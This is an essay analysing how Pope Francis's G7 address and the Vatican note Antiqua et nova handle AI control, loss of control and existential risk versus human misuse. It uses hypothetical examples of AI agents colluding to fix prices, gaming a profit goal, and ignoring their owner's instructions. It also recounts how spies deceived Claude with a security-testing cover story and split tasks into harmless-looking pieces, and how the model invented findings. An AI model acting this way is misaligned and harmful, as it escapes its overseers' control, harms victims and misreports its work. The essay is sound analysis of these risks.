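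Francis also considered how tools shape culture. Returning to the example of the knife, he said that it had shaped the lives of the people who made it, helping them survive the cold but also letting them develop the art of warfare. He expected complex tools to shape people's lives even more. A footnote credits the media writers Marshall McLuhan and John M. Culkin. If a tool forms its users' habits and wishes, they are not entirely free to use it well.

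The remaining answer is that the systems themselves make a difference, because they go on adapting and choosing after the programmers have finished. This fits the reason Francis gave. He wrote that the point is "all the more true" because it is highly likely that AI programs will soon be able to communicate directly with each other to improve their performance. This reason concerns the machines, and he would have had little cause to mention it if he had been thinking only of weak laws or bad habits. His reference to the *original* purposes also supports this reading, since it implies that a system may later serve different ones, although users could also cause that change by putting the system to a new purpose.

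The technical answer therefore seems to explain this sentence best, and the other two explain the sentences near it. All three could be true.

Adding a second shop to the example makes the extent of this concession clearer. Suppose two shopkeepers on the same street each have a pricing agent, and the agents exchange information about stock to improve their performance. After some weeks, the agents are keeping prices high at both shops, though neither the shopkeepers nor the programmers told them to collude. The good use of the agents is now out of everyone's control, as Francis predicted, even though either shopkeeper could switch her agent off that same afternoon.

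That keeps the accidental cartel short of loss of control over a system. Francis conceded that users and programmers will not fully direct advanced AI, but he did not say whether they could correct or stop it. His sentence applies to the cartel and would also apply to an agent that nobody can switch off, and he did not distinguish the two. It is still the clearest admission in his two main texts of 2024 that the people closest to a system may not determine its outcomes.

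### What the leaders heard

Francis did not read this sentence aloud to the G7 leaders. He told them that he had a long and a short version of the speech and would read only the short one. Speakers at the session had a time limit, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), and the full text went into the official record. The Vatican published both versions in Italian in the Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024), so readers can compare them.

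| Point in the written address | Did Francis read it aloud? |
|---|---|
| AI is above all a tool | Yes |
| AI is a tool of its own kind | Yes |
| The knife, whose good use depends only on its user | No |
| AI can make choices independent of the person | No |
| Machines choose, people decide | Yes |
| What a decision is, and its link with wisdom | No |
| People must keep a space for meaningful control | Yes |
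| States should ban lethal autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Users and programmers will not fully control good use | No |
| Programs will probably communicate with each other | No |
| How AI works, and why programmers struggle to understand it | No |

The cuts bring the spoken version much closer than the written one to the ordinary view of AI as a tool. The leaders heard that AI is a tool of its own kind, but not why. Francis left out the plain statement that AI can make independent choices and kept the milder one that machines *seem* to choose independently.

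In one of a few added remarks, he recommended *Lord of the World*, an early twentieth-century English novel about a future without politics in which everything becomes uniform. Here he was apparently thinking more about people losing their differences and their say than about machines escaping their makers' control.

Francis may still have thought the sentence on users and programmers important, even though he did not read it aloud. He also cut the whole explanation of how AI works, probably for length, and the Vatican presents the longer text as the complete version of his address. But how often a pope repeats a teaching is one sign of its weight, and by that measure the sentence has less weight than the request for human control. Francis wrote that request, read it aloud, and repeated it a month later in his message to the meeting in Hiroshima.

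Press reports by Tulloch and Catholic News Service also left out the statement that users and programmers will lack full control. Both reported on the students' essays and on the program that helps a judge decide whether to release prisoners. Francis had not read either passage aloud, so they were working from the full text. Tulloch gave a good deal of space to the difference between choosing and deciding, and Catholic News Service to the need for politics.

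This may partly explain why the commentator in Il Sussidiario complained that Francis had reduced AI to an ethical matter, as though it were an instrument and humanity only had to decide how to use it. That is a fairly accurate description of what the leaders heard, but it is less fair to the written address, where Francis said that deciding how to use the instrument would not be quite enough.

### AI as chained algebra

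In the written address, Francis predicted that nobody will fully control the good use of advanced AI, but he then immediately explained how AI works in a way that made it sound rather harmless.

Francis describes AI as a tool that solves problems by means of "a logical chaining of algebraic operations" on categories of data, which it compares to discover correlations. He gives the example of multiplying X by Y if X is greater than Y, and otherwise dividing X by Y. Because the method is algebra, it can examine only what somebody has expressed in numbers. This is why a program that predicts reoffending cannot take into account that a prisoner may surprise everyone.

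Francis thought even less of generative AI. He wrote that, strictly speaking, it is not generative, because it searches large stores of data for information and puts it together in the style the user wants. In his account, it repeats what it finds without developing new analyses or concepts, and it treats a notion as more valid the more often it finds it. He proposed calling it "reinforcing" instead.

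If AI only calculates and rearranges existing material, it is hard to see why its programmers would have trouble controlling it, or why Pope Francis needed to warn the G7 about it in 2024.

Part of the answer is that simple operations can add up to complex behaviour. A chess program consists entirely of arithmetic, yet its programmer may be unable to predict its next move or win a single game against it. The algebra is therefore no objection to the warning, because knowing what a machine is made of reveals very little about what it can do.

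Francis also included two facts that support the warning. He wrote that AI improves through self-learning, which involves "the self-modification of its calculation processes", and that the algorithms for very complex problems are so sophisticated that programmers themselves find it difficult to understand exactly how they reach their results. In January, Pope Francis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, had said only that the workings of the new technology are beyond most of us. Programmers might fail to control the use of a system that changes its own calculations in ways they cannot follow, but Francis never made this connection. He used the difficulty of understanding AI to argue that people should not treat its answers as certain, and his only support for the warning about users and programmers was that programs would communicate.

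The claim that AI merely repeats is harder to reconcile with the rest. An agent that makes independent choices to reach a goal may find a route that nobody has described before, which is a large part of why it is useful and dangerous. Francis restricted the claim about repetition to generative AI, so he may have had two kinds of product in mind, a chatbot that writes a student's essay and a system that acts. But he did not mention that the same model can do both. A program that writes text can also place orders, send messages and run other programs once someone connects it to the necessary systems.

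Some of this was wrong, or at least too simple, when he wrote it. A language model normally produces text piece by piece, using a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than looking up answers in a store of documents, although some products add a search engine. The rule about X and Y is the kind of instruction a programmer writes by hand, whereas the systems that worry researchers have learned most of their behaviour from examples or by trial and error. AI had also already done more than rearrange human material. In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

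Other parts have become dated. Francis expected quantum computers to make algorithms even harder to understand, but systems have become larger and more opaque on conventional chips. He described generative AI as packaging existing text. That recognisably described an AI-written student essay in 2024, but it fits the agents that companies now sell much less well, because customers buy them to carry out tasks. Within eight months, the Vatican's own dicasteries had gone further, writing in *Antiqua et nova* about AI reaching solutions that its programmers did not foresee.

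The warning has held up better than the explanation that follows it. Programs now communicate with each other, and many developers would accept that they do not fully control whether what they make is used well. The claim that AI can only repeat what it finds might have reassured readers, but it has aged worst. If it were true, people would mainly have to watch for old errors and prejudices in new forms, as Francis rightly said they should, and would have less reason to monitor what the system does next.

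## Antiqua et nova on responsibility and weakening control

Francis warned about control in his G7 address, but his account of AI did little to support the warning. Antiqua et nova, issued by two of his departments seven months later, describes the technology more accurately and, in one sentence, attributes the problem to the AI models themselves.

*Antiqua et nova* has six chapters: an introduction, a description of AI, a long explanation of what the Catholic tradition means by human intelligence, a set of ethical principles, their application to ten areas of life, and closing reflections on wisdom. The sentence on weakening control is in paragraph 45, in the chapter on ethics, under a heading about helping human freedom and decision-making. It is therefore part of an argument about who answers for decisions, and it makes most sense when read with the paragraphs that lead up to it.

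### What the dicasteries think AI is

In paragraph 3, the dicasteries worry that AI can produce texts and images that people cannot tell from human work, which they fear will deepen a crisis of truth in public life. They also worry that AI makes certain choices autonomously, adapts to new situations and finds solutions its programmers did not foresee. They conclude that AI raises "fundamental questions about ethical responsibility and human safety".

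This concern about safety does not depend on misuse, since a system whose makers cannot foresee its solutions may be dangerous even if everyone who handles it is careful. *Antiqua et nova* goes on to discuss responsibility at length, but it has no section on safety, and none of the ten headings in its chapter on specific questions mentions safety.

Paragraph 8 improves on the explanation Francis gave the G7, where he described AI as a chain of algebraic operations. The dicasteries write that most current systems rely on statistical inference rather than logical deduction, meaning that they find patterns in large datasets and use them to predict. A system that finds its own patterns may well produce something nobody wrote down, so it makes sense that the dicasteries credit AI with novel solutions. They cite the G7 address in a footnote and keep Francis's remark that AI adapts, but they leave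 out his statement there that generative AI only repeats what it finds.

*Antiqua et nova* is less accurate about the kinds of AI that exist. It calls present systems "narrow AI", typically built for specific and limited functions such as translating languages, predicting the path of a storm or answering questions. The only other category is AGI, which paragraph 9 describes as something researchers hope to build. But a model that answers questions about tax law can often also write software, plan a journey and run an online store. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such systems general-purpose AI, and its loss-of-control scenarios are about them. A reader who has only the two categories might assume that losing control is a problem only for some hypothetical future machine. *Antiqua et nova* does not draw that conclusion, and paragraph 45 refers simply to "AI models".

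In paragraph 9, Antiqua et nova also mentions superintelligence and reports that some people fear such possibilities could one day "eclipse the human person", while others welcome the change. A footnote distinguishes transhumanists, who expect technology to free people from their biological limits, from posthumanists, who expect it to change people so much that they are no longer truly human. The dicasteries criticise both for treating the body as an obstacle. A researcher who fears superintelligence because nobody could switch it off belongs to neither group. AI safety concentrates on superintelligence, but the dicasteries discussed what it would mean for human identity rather than whether people could control it.

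Antiqua et nova objects mainly, from paragraph 10 onwards, to the word "intelligence". It says that intelligence in a person belongs to the whole person, while in AI the word has only a functional meaning. The dicasteries are arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the roles they play. For a functionalist, pain is an inner state that, for instance, is caused by injury and makes the sufferer cry out and pull away. Anything with states that play the right roles would have a mind, whatever it is made of. The dicasteries think this reduces the mind to its functions, and they add in note 10 that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature".

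*Antiqua et nova* holds that an AGI would perform the tasks of an intelligent being without being one, and that better performance would not change this. It makes a similar criticism of the Turing Test in paragraph 11. The test counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human's, regardless of how the machine produces that behaviour. The document concludes in paragraph 12 that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

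None of this limits what an AGI could do, because the dicasteries define AGI as a system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. Those tasks include making plans and persuading people.

In footnote 7, *Antiqua et nova* explains that it uses terms for AI's outputs and processes figuratively. So when it later says that systems learn and pursue goals, it does not mean that machines have purposes of their own. In this figurative sense, a thermostat pursues a temperature of twenty degrees. People can still lose control of a system that pursues goals only in this sense, as when heating fails to switch off.

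### What AI lacks

*Antiqua et nova* lists AI's limits in paragraphs 30 to 35. Many follow from AI's lack of a body and a personal history. People can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and the document holds that no device working only with data can match such experiences.

Antiqua et nova gives its best reason for distinguishing human intelligence from AI in paragraph 34. If intelligence were only performance, people who perform less, such as an unborn child, an unconscious person or an old person who is suffering, would seem to be worth less. The temptation to rank people by their usefulness may grow as machines outperform more people at more tasks. The dicasteries answer that a person's worth never depended on skill, and this answer will hold however good machines become.

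Some of the wording in *Antiqua et nova* is looser than its argument requires. In paragraph 32, the document says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which suggests that AI might do so later, although note 10 leaves little room for that. In paragraph 30, it describes AI as making decisions, but in paragraph 46 it quotes Francis's distinction, in which machines only choose and people decide. Note 7 probably covers the second case, since the document explains there that such terms are figurative.

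According to a commentary published by AI and Faith, the dicasteries make an uneven comparison between a functional account of AI and an ideal account of human beings, many of whom show little commitment to truth or to the care of the world. Another criticism in the commentary is that the dicasteries overlook the many workers on whom language models depend. This seems a little harsh, because they do mention in paragraph 105, though only in passing, that human labour sustains AI.

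### Who answers for an opaque system

The ethics chapter starts from a broad form of the tool view. Antiqua et nova says in paragraph 39 that people design AI systems and determine their purposes, and that between a machine and a human being, only the human is a moral agent. AI can serve good or bad ends, like anything people make. Paragraphs 41 and 42 add that good ends are not enough, because the means and the idea of the human person that developers build into a system also matter. For example, a hiring program that gives extra points to applicants who answer emails at midnight reflects a view of what a good worker is, even if the employer never thought about it.

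When such a system does harm, the dicasteries want to trace responsibility to particular people (paragraph 44), which is harder when the system learns. In what they call "bottom-up approaches", the system derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote, and the answers of very deep networks can be hard to explain. If the bank's mortgage program treats somebody unfairly, the firm that supplied the data, the programmers and the loan officer may each say truthfully that they did not choose that result.

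The dicasteries also point out that results may become clear only in the medium to long term. A bank, for example, might need five years to notice that its program has almost stopped lending in one part of the city. By then the programmers may have left, and the bank may have replaced the program twice.

*Antiqua et nova* calls for human decision-makers to bear ultimate responsibility, with accountability at every stage. This rule is sensible because otherwise nobody might have to compensate the people the bank refused. It is less clear that the rule is fair, since people usually blame someone only for what she could have known or prevented, and the loan officer could do neither.

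The dicasteries give at least a partial answer in paragraph 46, where they write that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". On this view, people become responsible by handing over power, so they remain responsible even if they later cannot understand or direct the system. Similarly, a farmer who burns stubble on a windy day is responsible if the fire destroys his neighbour's barn, even if he could not control it once it had spread. This seems the best defence of the dicasteries' position, because it lets them hold people responsible while admitting that control can weaken. However, holding people responsible in this way does not prevent the harm that weakened control can cause.

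### Paragraph 45, sentence by sentence

*Antiqua et nova* states in the first sentence of paragraph 45 that, besides determining who is responsible, it is essential to identify the objectives given to AI systems. "Identify" could mean looking up what the developers specified or investigating what a system actually pursues. The two may differ, and a difference would be a sign of misalignment. The word "given" suggests the first meaning.

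Antiqua et nova begins the second sentence by conceding that AI systems may use "unsupervised autonomous learning mechanisms" and that they sometimes follow paths that people cannot reconstruct. The word "unsupervised" is less alarming than it sounds, because in machine learning it means that nobody has attached the right answers to the training data. Engineers may still watch the whole process closely. The second concession is more important because opacity, which made it hard to assign blame in paragraph 44, here also makes it hard to know what a system is doing on the way to its goal.

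Despite these concessions, *Antiqua et nova* says that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them" and are governed by processes that designers and programmers established. This is firmer than Pope Francis's peace message, in which he expected people to determine *or enable* the purpose of what machines do, because it leaves out the looser verb, *enable*. Whether the claim is true depends partly on evidence from AI research, and the document cites none here.

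The first two sentences of this paragraph in Antiqua et nova present the usual view of AI as a tool and mention its opacity. But the third says that as AI models become more capable of independent learning, the ability to control them, and so to ensure that they serve human purposes, "may effectively diminish".

The sentence is about control over the models themselves. The cause of the weakening is also in the models, since the sentence mentions no malicious user, careless programmer or greedy company. People might follow the Rome Call fully and still find that control weakens as the systems learn more independently. Of the three meanings of losing control, this is closest to loss of control over a system.

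*Antiqua et nova* says only that control may diminish, not that it will disappear. "Effectively" probably means "in practice", so people could keep their formal authority over a system while losing some of their ability to use it. For example, a shopkeeper could still have the right to tell her AI agent to leave the prices alone but be less able to make it comply. The document does not specify which systems it means, how quickly control might weaken, or whether people could recover it.

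It is also unclear how the third sentence fits with the second. If AI systems always pursue goals that people assigned, why would people need control to make them serve human purposes?

A system can pursue an assigned goal and still defeat the purpose behind it. If a shopkeeper tells her AI agent to increase profits, it might triple the price of bottled water during a flood. This would serve the goal she gave it, but she would never have wanted it. A more capable agent would find more ways to do this, so better learning could weaken her control even though the goal was still hers.

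"Human purposes" could also mean humanity's purposes rather than those of the person who set the goal. The video app, for example, serves its owner's purposes and harms the family. But the owner is the problem in that case, and independent learning would be an odd reason to give for it.

A third reading is that learning can change what a system pursues. This reading best explains why the dicasteries blamed independent learning, but it contradicts their claim that systems *ultimately* pursue assigned goals. The first reading is probably right, since it lets both sentences be true. Someone who works on AI safety might still see a description of misalignment here, and the third sentence by itself doesn't rule that out.

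The dicasteries end the paragraph with a "critical question", which they leave open: how can people make sure that AI is "ordered" to their good "and not against them"? In Catholic moral theology, to order something means to direct it towards its proper end. "Against them" is strong language given how firmly the dicasteries call AI a tool, and they do not explain who or what might turn the systems against people.

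### A missing footnote

*Antiqua et nova* has 215 footnotes, but none in paragraph 45. The paragraphs before and after it both cite Francis's G7 address, *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024), so the dicasteries were using the address when they wrote this part of the note, or at least when they added the references. In that address, Francis predicted that neither users nor programmers would fully control the good use of advanced AI.

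*Antiqua et nova* often quotes the address but never quotes that prediction. Paragraph 100, on weapons, quotes the address's ban on machines that choose to kill but omits the next sentence, where he makes the prediction.

The dicasteries may have had a good reason not to cite Francis. He wrote about good use, while they wrote about control over models. He explained the problem by programs communicating with each other, and they explained it by independent learning. Perhaps they thought his sentence did not quite support their point, or perhaps someone drafted paragraph 45 separately, but nothing in the note confirms either. A footnote would have shown readers that a pope had already written something close to this. Without it, the note's most serious admission about control looks like a passing thought of the two dicasteries.

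### What follows the admission

*Antiqua et nova* returns to responsibility in paragraph 46, placing it first on developers and operators, though users share it. It says that algorithms that help people decide should be trustworthy, secure, transparent and robust enough to handle inconsistencies, in order to reduce bias and unintended side effects. It also says that regulation should keep every legal entity accountable for its use of AI, and that users should avoid depending on AI too much when they make decisions.

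The principles in Antiqua et nova resemble the Rome Call's, with more attention to law and dependence. Its references to robustness and side effects are somewhat relevant to weakening control. Transparency would also help, but the dicasteries have just explained that deep networks are hard to understand and that people cannot always reconstruct what AI systems do. They ask for transparency without discussing how developers could achieve it in such systems. The warning about dependence concerns decisions that people have delegated but can still take back.

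*Antiqua et nova* states in paragraph 48 that AI "must be directed by human intelligence". This does not contradict paragraph 45, because people can have a duty to do something that is getting harder. But the document asked in paragraph 45 how people can direct AI, and paragraph 48 only repeats that they must.

Seventy-two paragraphs follow the admission. In none of them do the dicasteries repeat that people may lose control over systems that learn. Six come near the subject:

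| Paragraph | What people may fail to oversee, control or foresee | Reason the dicasteries give |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | The data that AI systems use | The datasets are too vast and complex for any one person |
| 99 | The instruments of war | Autonomous weapons make war easier to wage |
| 101 | AI capable of large-scale destruction | Some researchers fear it could act in ways that threaten humanity's survival |
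| 102 | AI's future capabilities | None |
| 104 | The world's resources | People are handing control of them to machines |
| 110 | The effects of AI's various uses | These may not be predictable at the start |

In paragraph 53, the dicasteries worry mainly about powerful companies controlling people through AI. They argue that AI becomes easier to manipulate for private gain when nobody can oversee all the data and accountability is unclear.

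In paragraph 110, the dicasteries want families, companies, governments and international bodies to respond to the effects of AI as they become clearer, since people cannot always predict them. That is reasonable advice for most technologies, and it would suit the mortgage program, but it assumes that people can still correct the system once they understand what it is doing. In the cases that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as loss of control, correction would be extremely costly or impossible, so responding afterwards might be too late.

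The silence has fair explanations. The dicasteries set out to compare AI with human intelligence, as the note's full title says. Few of the parents and pastors they wrote for will ever adjust a model's training, and paragraph 49 acknowledges that the list of specific questions is not exhaustive. But the dicasteries had called this question critical, and they still gave it less space than the effect of chatbots on children's manners towards their teachers.

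### Tools, idols and blame

*Antiqua et nova* describes AI as a tool most plainly after paragraph 45, in statements that at first sight seem to withdraw what that paragraph says. In paragraph 59, it says that people must understand generative AI for what it is, "a tool, not a person". In paragraph 112, it says that people should use AI only as a tool that complements human intelligence.

Both statements are about AI's effect on people more than about control. Paragraph 59 concerns human relationships and is meant to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a friend. A person could accept it completely and still worry about a tool that does not stop. Paragraph 112 makes a recommendation that would be unnecessary if AI could only ever complement human intelligence. There *Antiqua et nova* quotes the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who thought the danger lay less in the growing number of machines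 than in the growing number of people who from childhood desire only what machines can give. Better-behaved machines might even make that danger worse.

In paragraph 104, the dicasteries use the word "control" again, observing that in some cases humanity is "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines. They are describing a delegated decision on a very large scale, but they do not ask whether people could take back what they cede. A water company that lets software decide which reservoirs to draw down, for example, can reverse that choice, at least while it still employs engineers who know how to do the work. The dicasteries turn instead to some scientists' optimism about AGI, and then to people who look to AI for meaning.

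*Antiqua et nova* warns against idolatry in paragraph 105. It says AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak or seems to. People who treat AI as something greater than themselves, with which to share their existence and responsibilities, risk making it a substitute for God. In the end they would be worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work. Paragraph 106 adds a passage from the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man is better than the idols he makes, since he has life and they never had any.

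*Antiqua et nova*'s warning about idolatry offers a plausible explanation of why people might keep delegating to machines after it has stopped being sensible. Someone who believes a machine is wiser than she is will stop checking its answers, and a society of such people could gradually lose control without any system resisting them.

The comparison with idols has a weakness, though, because AI agents can act. The psalm that the dicasteries quote goes on to mock idols for having hands that cannot feel and feet that cannot walk. An idol does nothing, so it can harm people only through their devotion to it. An agent that places orders and moves money could do damage while serving an owner who has no reverence for it.

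*Antiqua et nova* also reassures readers in paragraph 105 that AI is "responsive to human input", though sixty paragraphs earlier it says that people's ability to keep control might diminish. A system can respond to people without obeying them. The shopkeeper's agent, for example, may answer all her messages politely while it goes on changing prices against her instructions.

Paragraph 111 cites the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev (d. 1948), who observed that people often blame machines for personal and social problems, but that "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". *Antiqua et nova* endorses this view and adds that the challenges of a technological society are ultimately spiritual.

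Berdyaev persuasively rejects excuses. A company whose agent has defrauded its customers should not be able to blame the agent. But blame and control are separate matters. Villages in the Alps build barriers against avalanches without blaming them. Even if every engineer and executive accepted full responsibility and became holier, the question in paragraph 45 would remain, because the dicasteries traced the difficulty there to how AI models learn. Better people would probably look harder for a solution, which would help, but they would still have to find one.

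### How commentators read the note

Most commentators read the note as a statement of the tool view. Catholic News Service's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document* reports the note's release and quotes the last sentence of paragraph 44, which requires that ultimate responsibility rest with human decision-makers. The article then turns to the difference between human and artificial intelligence and does not discuss the paragraph on weakening control.

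Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican's newspaper, did almost the same thing ten days after the note's release. He wrote that AI remains a "machine" and that moral responsibility stays with those who design and use it. He then paraphrased the end of paragraph 44 and returned to paragraph 42, on ends and means. He did not mention the one passage that complicates this picture, though readers might have expected an official Vatican commentator to explain it.

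Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, wrote a more searching review in Commonweal. He thinks the dicasteries meant to temper both hopes and fears about AGI, and he describes AI systems as "tools, not independent agents" because they lack consciousness and free will. The dicasteries would agree that AI lacks both, but they wrote in paragraph 3 that it makes some choices autonomously, which is a kind of independence that requires neither. Banchoff thinks they underestimated one development, which concerns attachment to machines rather than control over them. He expects AI agents that read people's emotions and know their private data to become trusted companions, and he wants regulation of the psychological and social effects.

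*Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After ‘Antiqua et Nova’* (2026), a commentary in the National Catholic Register, acknowledges that computers no longer simply follow a defined set of rules and have "a certain autonomy" in solving problems. It then concludes that AI cannot think and devotes most of the remaining space to human dignity, without discussing what people should do about this autonomy.

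Other writers focused on different parts of the note. National Catholic Reporter wrote about control, but meant the control that a few technology giants have over AI. The Church Times (2025) quoted passages on AI's limits. Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) treated the danger of idolatry as the note's essential teaching, and the programmer Willison (2025) quoted the idolatry paragraph on his blog. Future of Being Human's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) compared the note with the first *International AI Safety Report*, published the same week, and found that both start from a similar premise, that AI fundamentally changes people's relationship with knowledge.

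The commentaries in Catholic News Service, the Vatican newspaper, Commonweal and the National Catholic Register, and the one by Filipović, all leave out the admission that control may diminish. The omission is understandable, because *Antiqua et nova* gives the admission one sentence and no footnote. A journalist summarising its 117 paragraphs would reasonably choose the points it repeats.

Filipović came closest to noticing that something was missing. He regretted that the dicasteries did not discuss global regulation or the step from ethics to design, and he asked how people could make AI democratic and secure it as a public good. He was thinking of the power of a few large companies. But a parliament that took over those companies' most advanced models would also have to find out whether it could control them.

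## Antiqua et nova on existential risk and human misuse

*Antiqua et nova* asks in paragraph 45 how people can keep AI from working against them, but it does not mention the fear that AI might threaten humanity's survival until paragraph 101. That paragraph is in a section on war and presents the threat as an extension of weapons that kill without human intervention. The next paragraph ranks it below the danger that malicious people will misuse AI.

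### From autonomous weapons to human survival

*Antiqua et nova* discusses war in paragraphs 98 to 103. It begins with peace, which it says people must build mainly through diplomacy, justice and development. Paragraph 99 grants that AI could help nations seek peace, then gives two reasons to worry about its use in weapons. The first, quoted from Francis, is that people who fight by remote control are less aware of the devastation they cause. The second is that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, although a state may fight only in self-defence and as a last resort. The instruments of war might then increase "well beyond the scope of human oversight" and set off an arms race.

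In this case, oversight weakens because of what governments choose to do, even if every weapon works as its makers intended. A government that can send machines instead of conscripts has fewer deaths to justify, so it may go to war more readily and with more weapons than its officers can supervise.

Paragraph 100 concerns weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention. *Antiqua et nova* repeats Francis's moral objection to them and his demand for "ever greater and proper human control". In footnote 185, it also takes the request for human control that he made to the G7 about AI programs in general and applies it to weapons. The problem in this paragraph is that a machine decides whether to strike, and requiring an officer to approve each strike would return that decision to a human.

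Paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et nova* says it is "a small step" from machines that can kill autonomously with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, it reports, some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in such technology because it could act in ways that threaten the survival of entire regions or even of humanity. The document adds that this danger "demands serious attention".

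The first part of the step, from one precise weapon to many, may well be small, because a factory that can build one drone able to recognise and kill a particular man can build a million. Going from a million drones, which somebody has to charge and launch, to the end of humanity is a much larger step, and the dicasteries do not explain how it would happen. Researchers who fear for humanity's survival often start instead with a general-purpose system, possibly one with no military involvement, that pursues the wrong goal and becomes able to resist correction.

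The sentence about researchers is still notable because it describes the technology itself as acting. But *Antiqua et nova* immediately connects this danger with an older one, quoting Francis's encyclical *Fratelli tutti* (2020) on technologies that give war "an uncontrollable destructive power over great numbers of innocent civilians". In that quotation, "uncontrollable" describes the destruction. A crew that drops a nuclear bomb on the intended city has kept control of the bomb, although it cannot choose who dies. A system that ignores its operators is a different problem, but *Antiqua et nova* moves from one to the other without noting the difference.

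### The ranking and its footnote

*Antiqua et nova* says in paragraph 102 that the "theoretical risks" of AI deserve attention, but that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is how individuals with malicious intentions might misuse it. This is weaker than its wording a few lines earlier, where it described a danger that demanded *serious* attention. The reason it gives is that AI, like any tool, "is an extension of human power", and while nobody can predict its future capabilities, past atrocities give clear warning of what people may do with it.

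Footnote 189 is the only source for the ranking, and it cites only the 2024 peace message. After discussing remote-controlled and autonomous weapons in that message, Pope Francis added that we cannot ignore the possibility of sophisticated weapons ending up in the wrong hands, where they might help terrorists or people who want to destabilise legitimate governments. He did not compare misuse with any other danger, and he was writing about weapons, while the dicasteries apply his words to AI as a whole. The ranking therefore seems to be the dicasteries' own.

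The other footnotes from 182 to 193 cite popes, the Second Vatican Council, the Catechism, a Vatican declaration on human dignity and the Holy See's mission to the United Nations. None names a researcher who fears existential risk, so a parent or pastor who wanted to examine the argument would not know where to look. The dicasteries do cite outside experts elsewhere in the note, including the computer scientist John McCarthy and a UN advisory body on AI.

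Antiqua et nova returns to human survival in paragraph 103, where it quotes John Paul II, who said in 2000 that humanity has instruments of unprecedented power and can turn the world into a garden or "a pile of rubble". To keep humanity from "spiraling into self-destruction", the document opposes all applications of technology that inherently threaten human life and dignity. It also asks for the highest level of ethical scrutiny for AI in armaments. The danger in this paragraph is that people might destroy themselves, rather than that technology might bring about the end of humanity, as in paragraph 101.

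Hurried readers may remember only the ranking. The Church Times quoted the sentence on human power and the warning about oversight of weapons, but left out the existential risk.

### Why misuse might come first

Misuse has already happened, which is one good reason to put it first. In November 2025, ten months after the note, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

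The attack's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Claude Code, a product for programmers, then mapped the victims' networks, found weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

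This case closely fits paragraph 102. People had the malicious intent and chose the targets, and AI extended their power by doing work that would otherwise have needed a team of experienced hackers. The group kept control of the system, since a person approved each major escalation, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, was for a time unable to keep it from doing harm. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

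Some outside experts doubt that the AI was so independent. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa finds the 90 per cent figure hard to believe and describes a hybrid attack in which people supervised the critical decisions. If she is right, humans did more of the work, which slightly strengthens the dicasteries' case.

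The method has also spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found the method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, with people still choosing the targets. One group, which the company links to Russian espionage, had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it can see only how people use its own models, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. They do make the word "individuals" in paragraph 102 look better chosen, because a single person can now do more. The word had seemed slightly odd beside the atrocities of history, since governments and armies committed most of them.

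History also supports the dicasteries' concern about human misuse, since there is a record of people trying to end the world and no comparable record for machines. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. By the mid-1990s, it had gained more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, mainly because it lacked competence, which AI might supply.

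Governments also have limited money and attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, an analysis from an American think tank, ranks the risks similarly on secular grounds. It recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks for now, though it expects that protection against existential threats will become necessary as AI approaches human abilities. Officials can also act on misuse immediately. After Anthropic discovered the espionage, it banned accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities. In January 2025, a minister would have found it much harder to decide what measures to order against a runaway system.

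### Systems that nobody meant as weapons

Discussing existential risk under the heading of war leaves out most AI. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control among the malfunctions. A system can malfunction even if nobody built or used it as a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that people find it harder to intervene before a failure does harm when AI agents work autonomously.

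In its discussion of war, *Antiqua et nova* demands strict scrutiny of AI in armaments, but it contains very little about systems such as an AI agent that runs an electricity grid. Such an agent does not "inherently" threaten human life, as a killer drone does. It is useful on most days and would be dangerous only if it went wrong.

The heading does not fit the misuse cases much better. Claude Code was a civilian product, and the spies combined it mostly with open-source security tools that anyone can download. A rule for military AI would not have covered Claude Code or those tools. So the dicasteries describe the danger they consider more pressing under a heading that excludes much of it.

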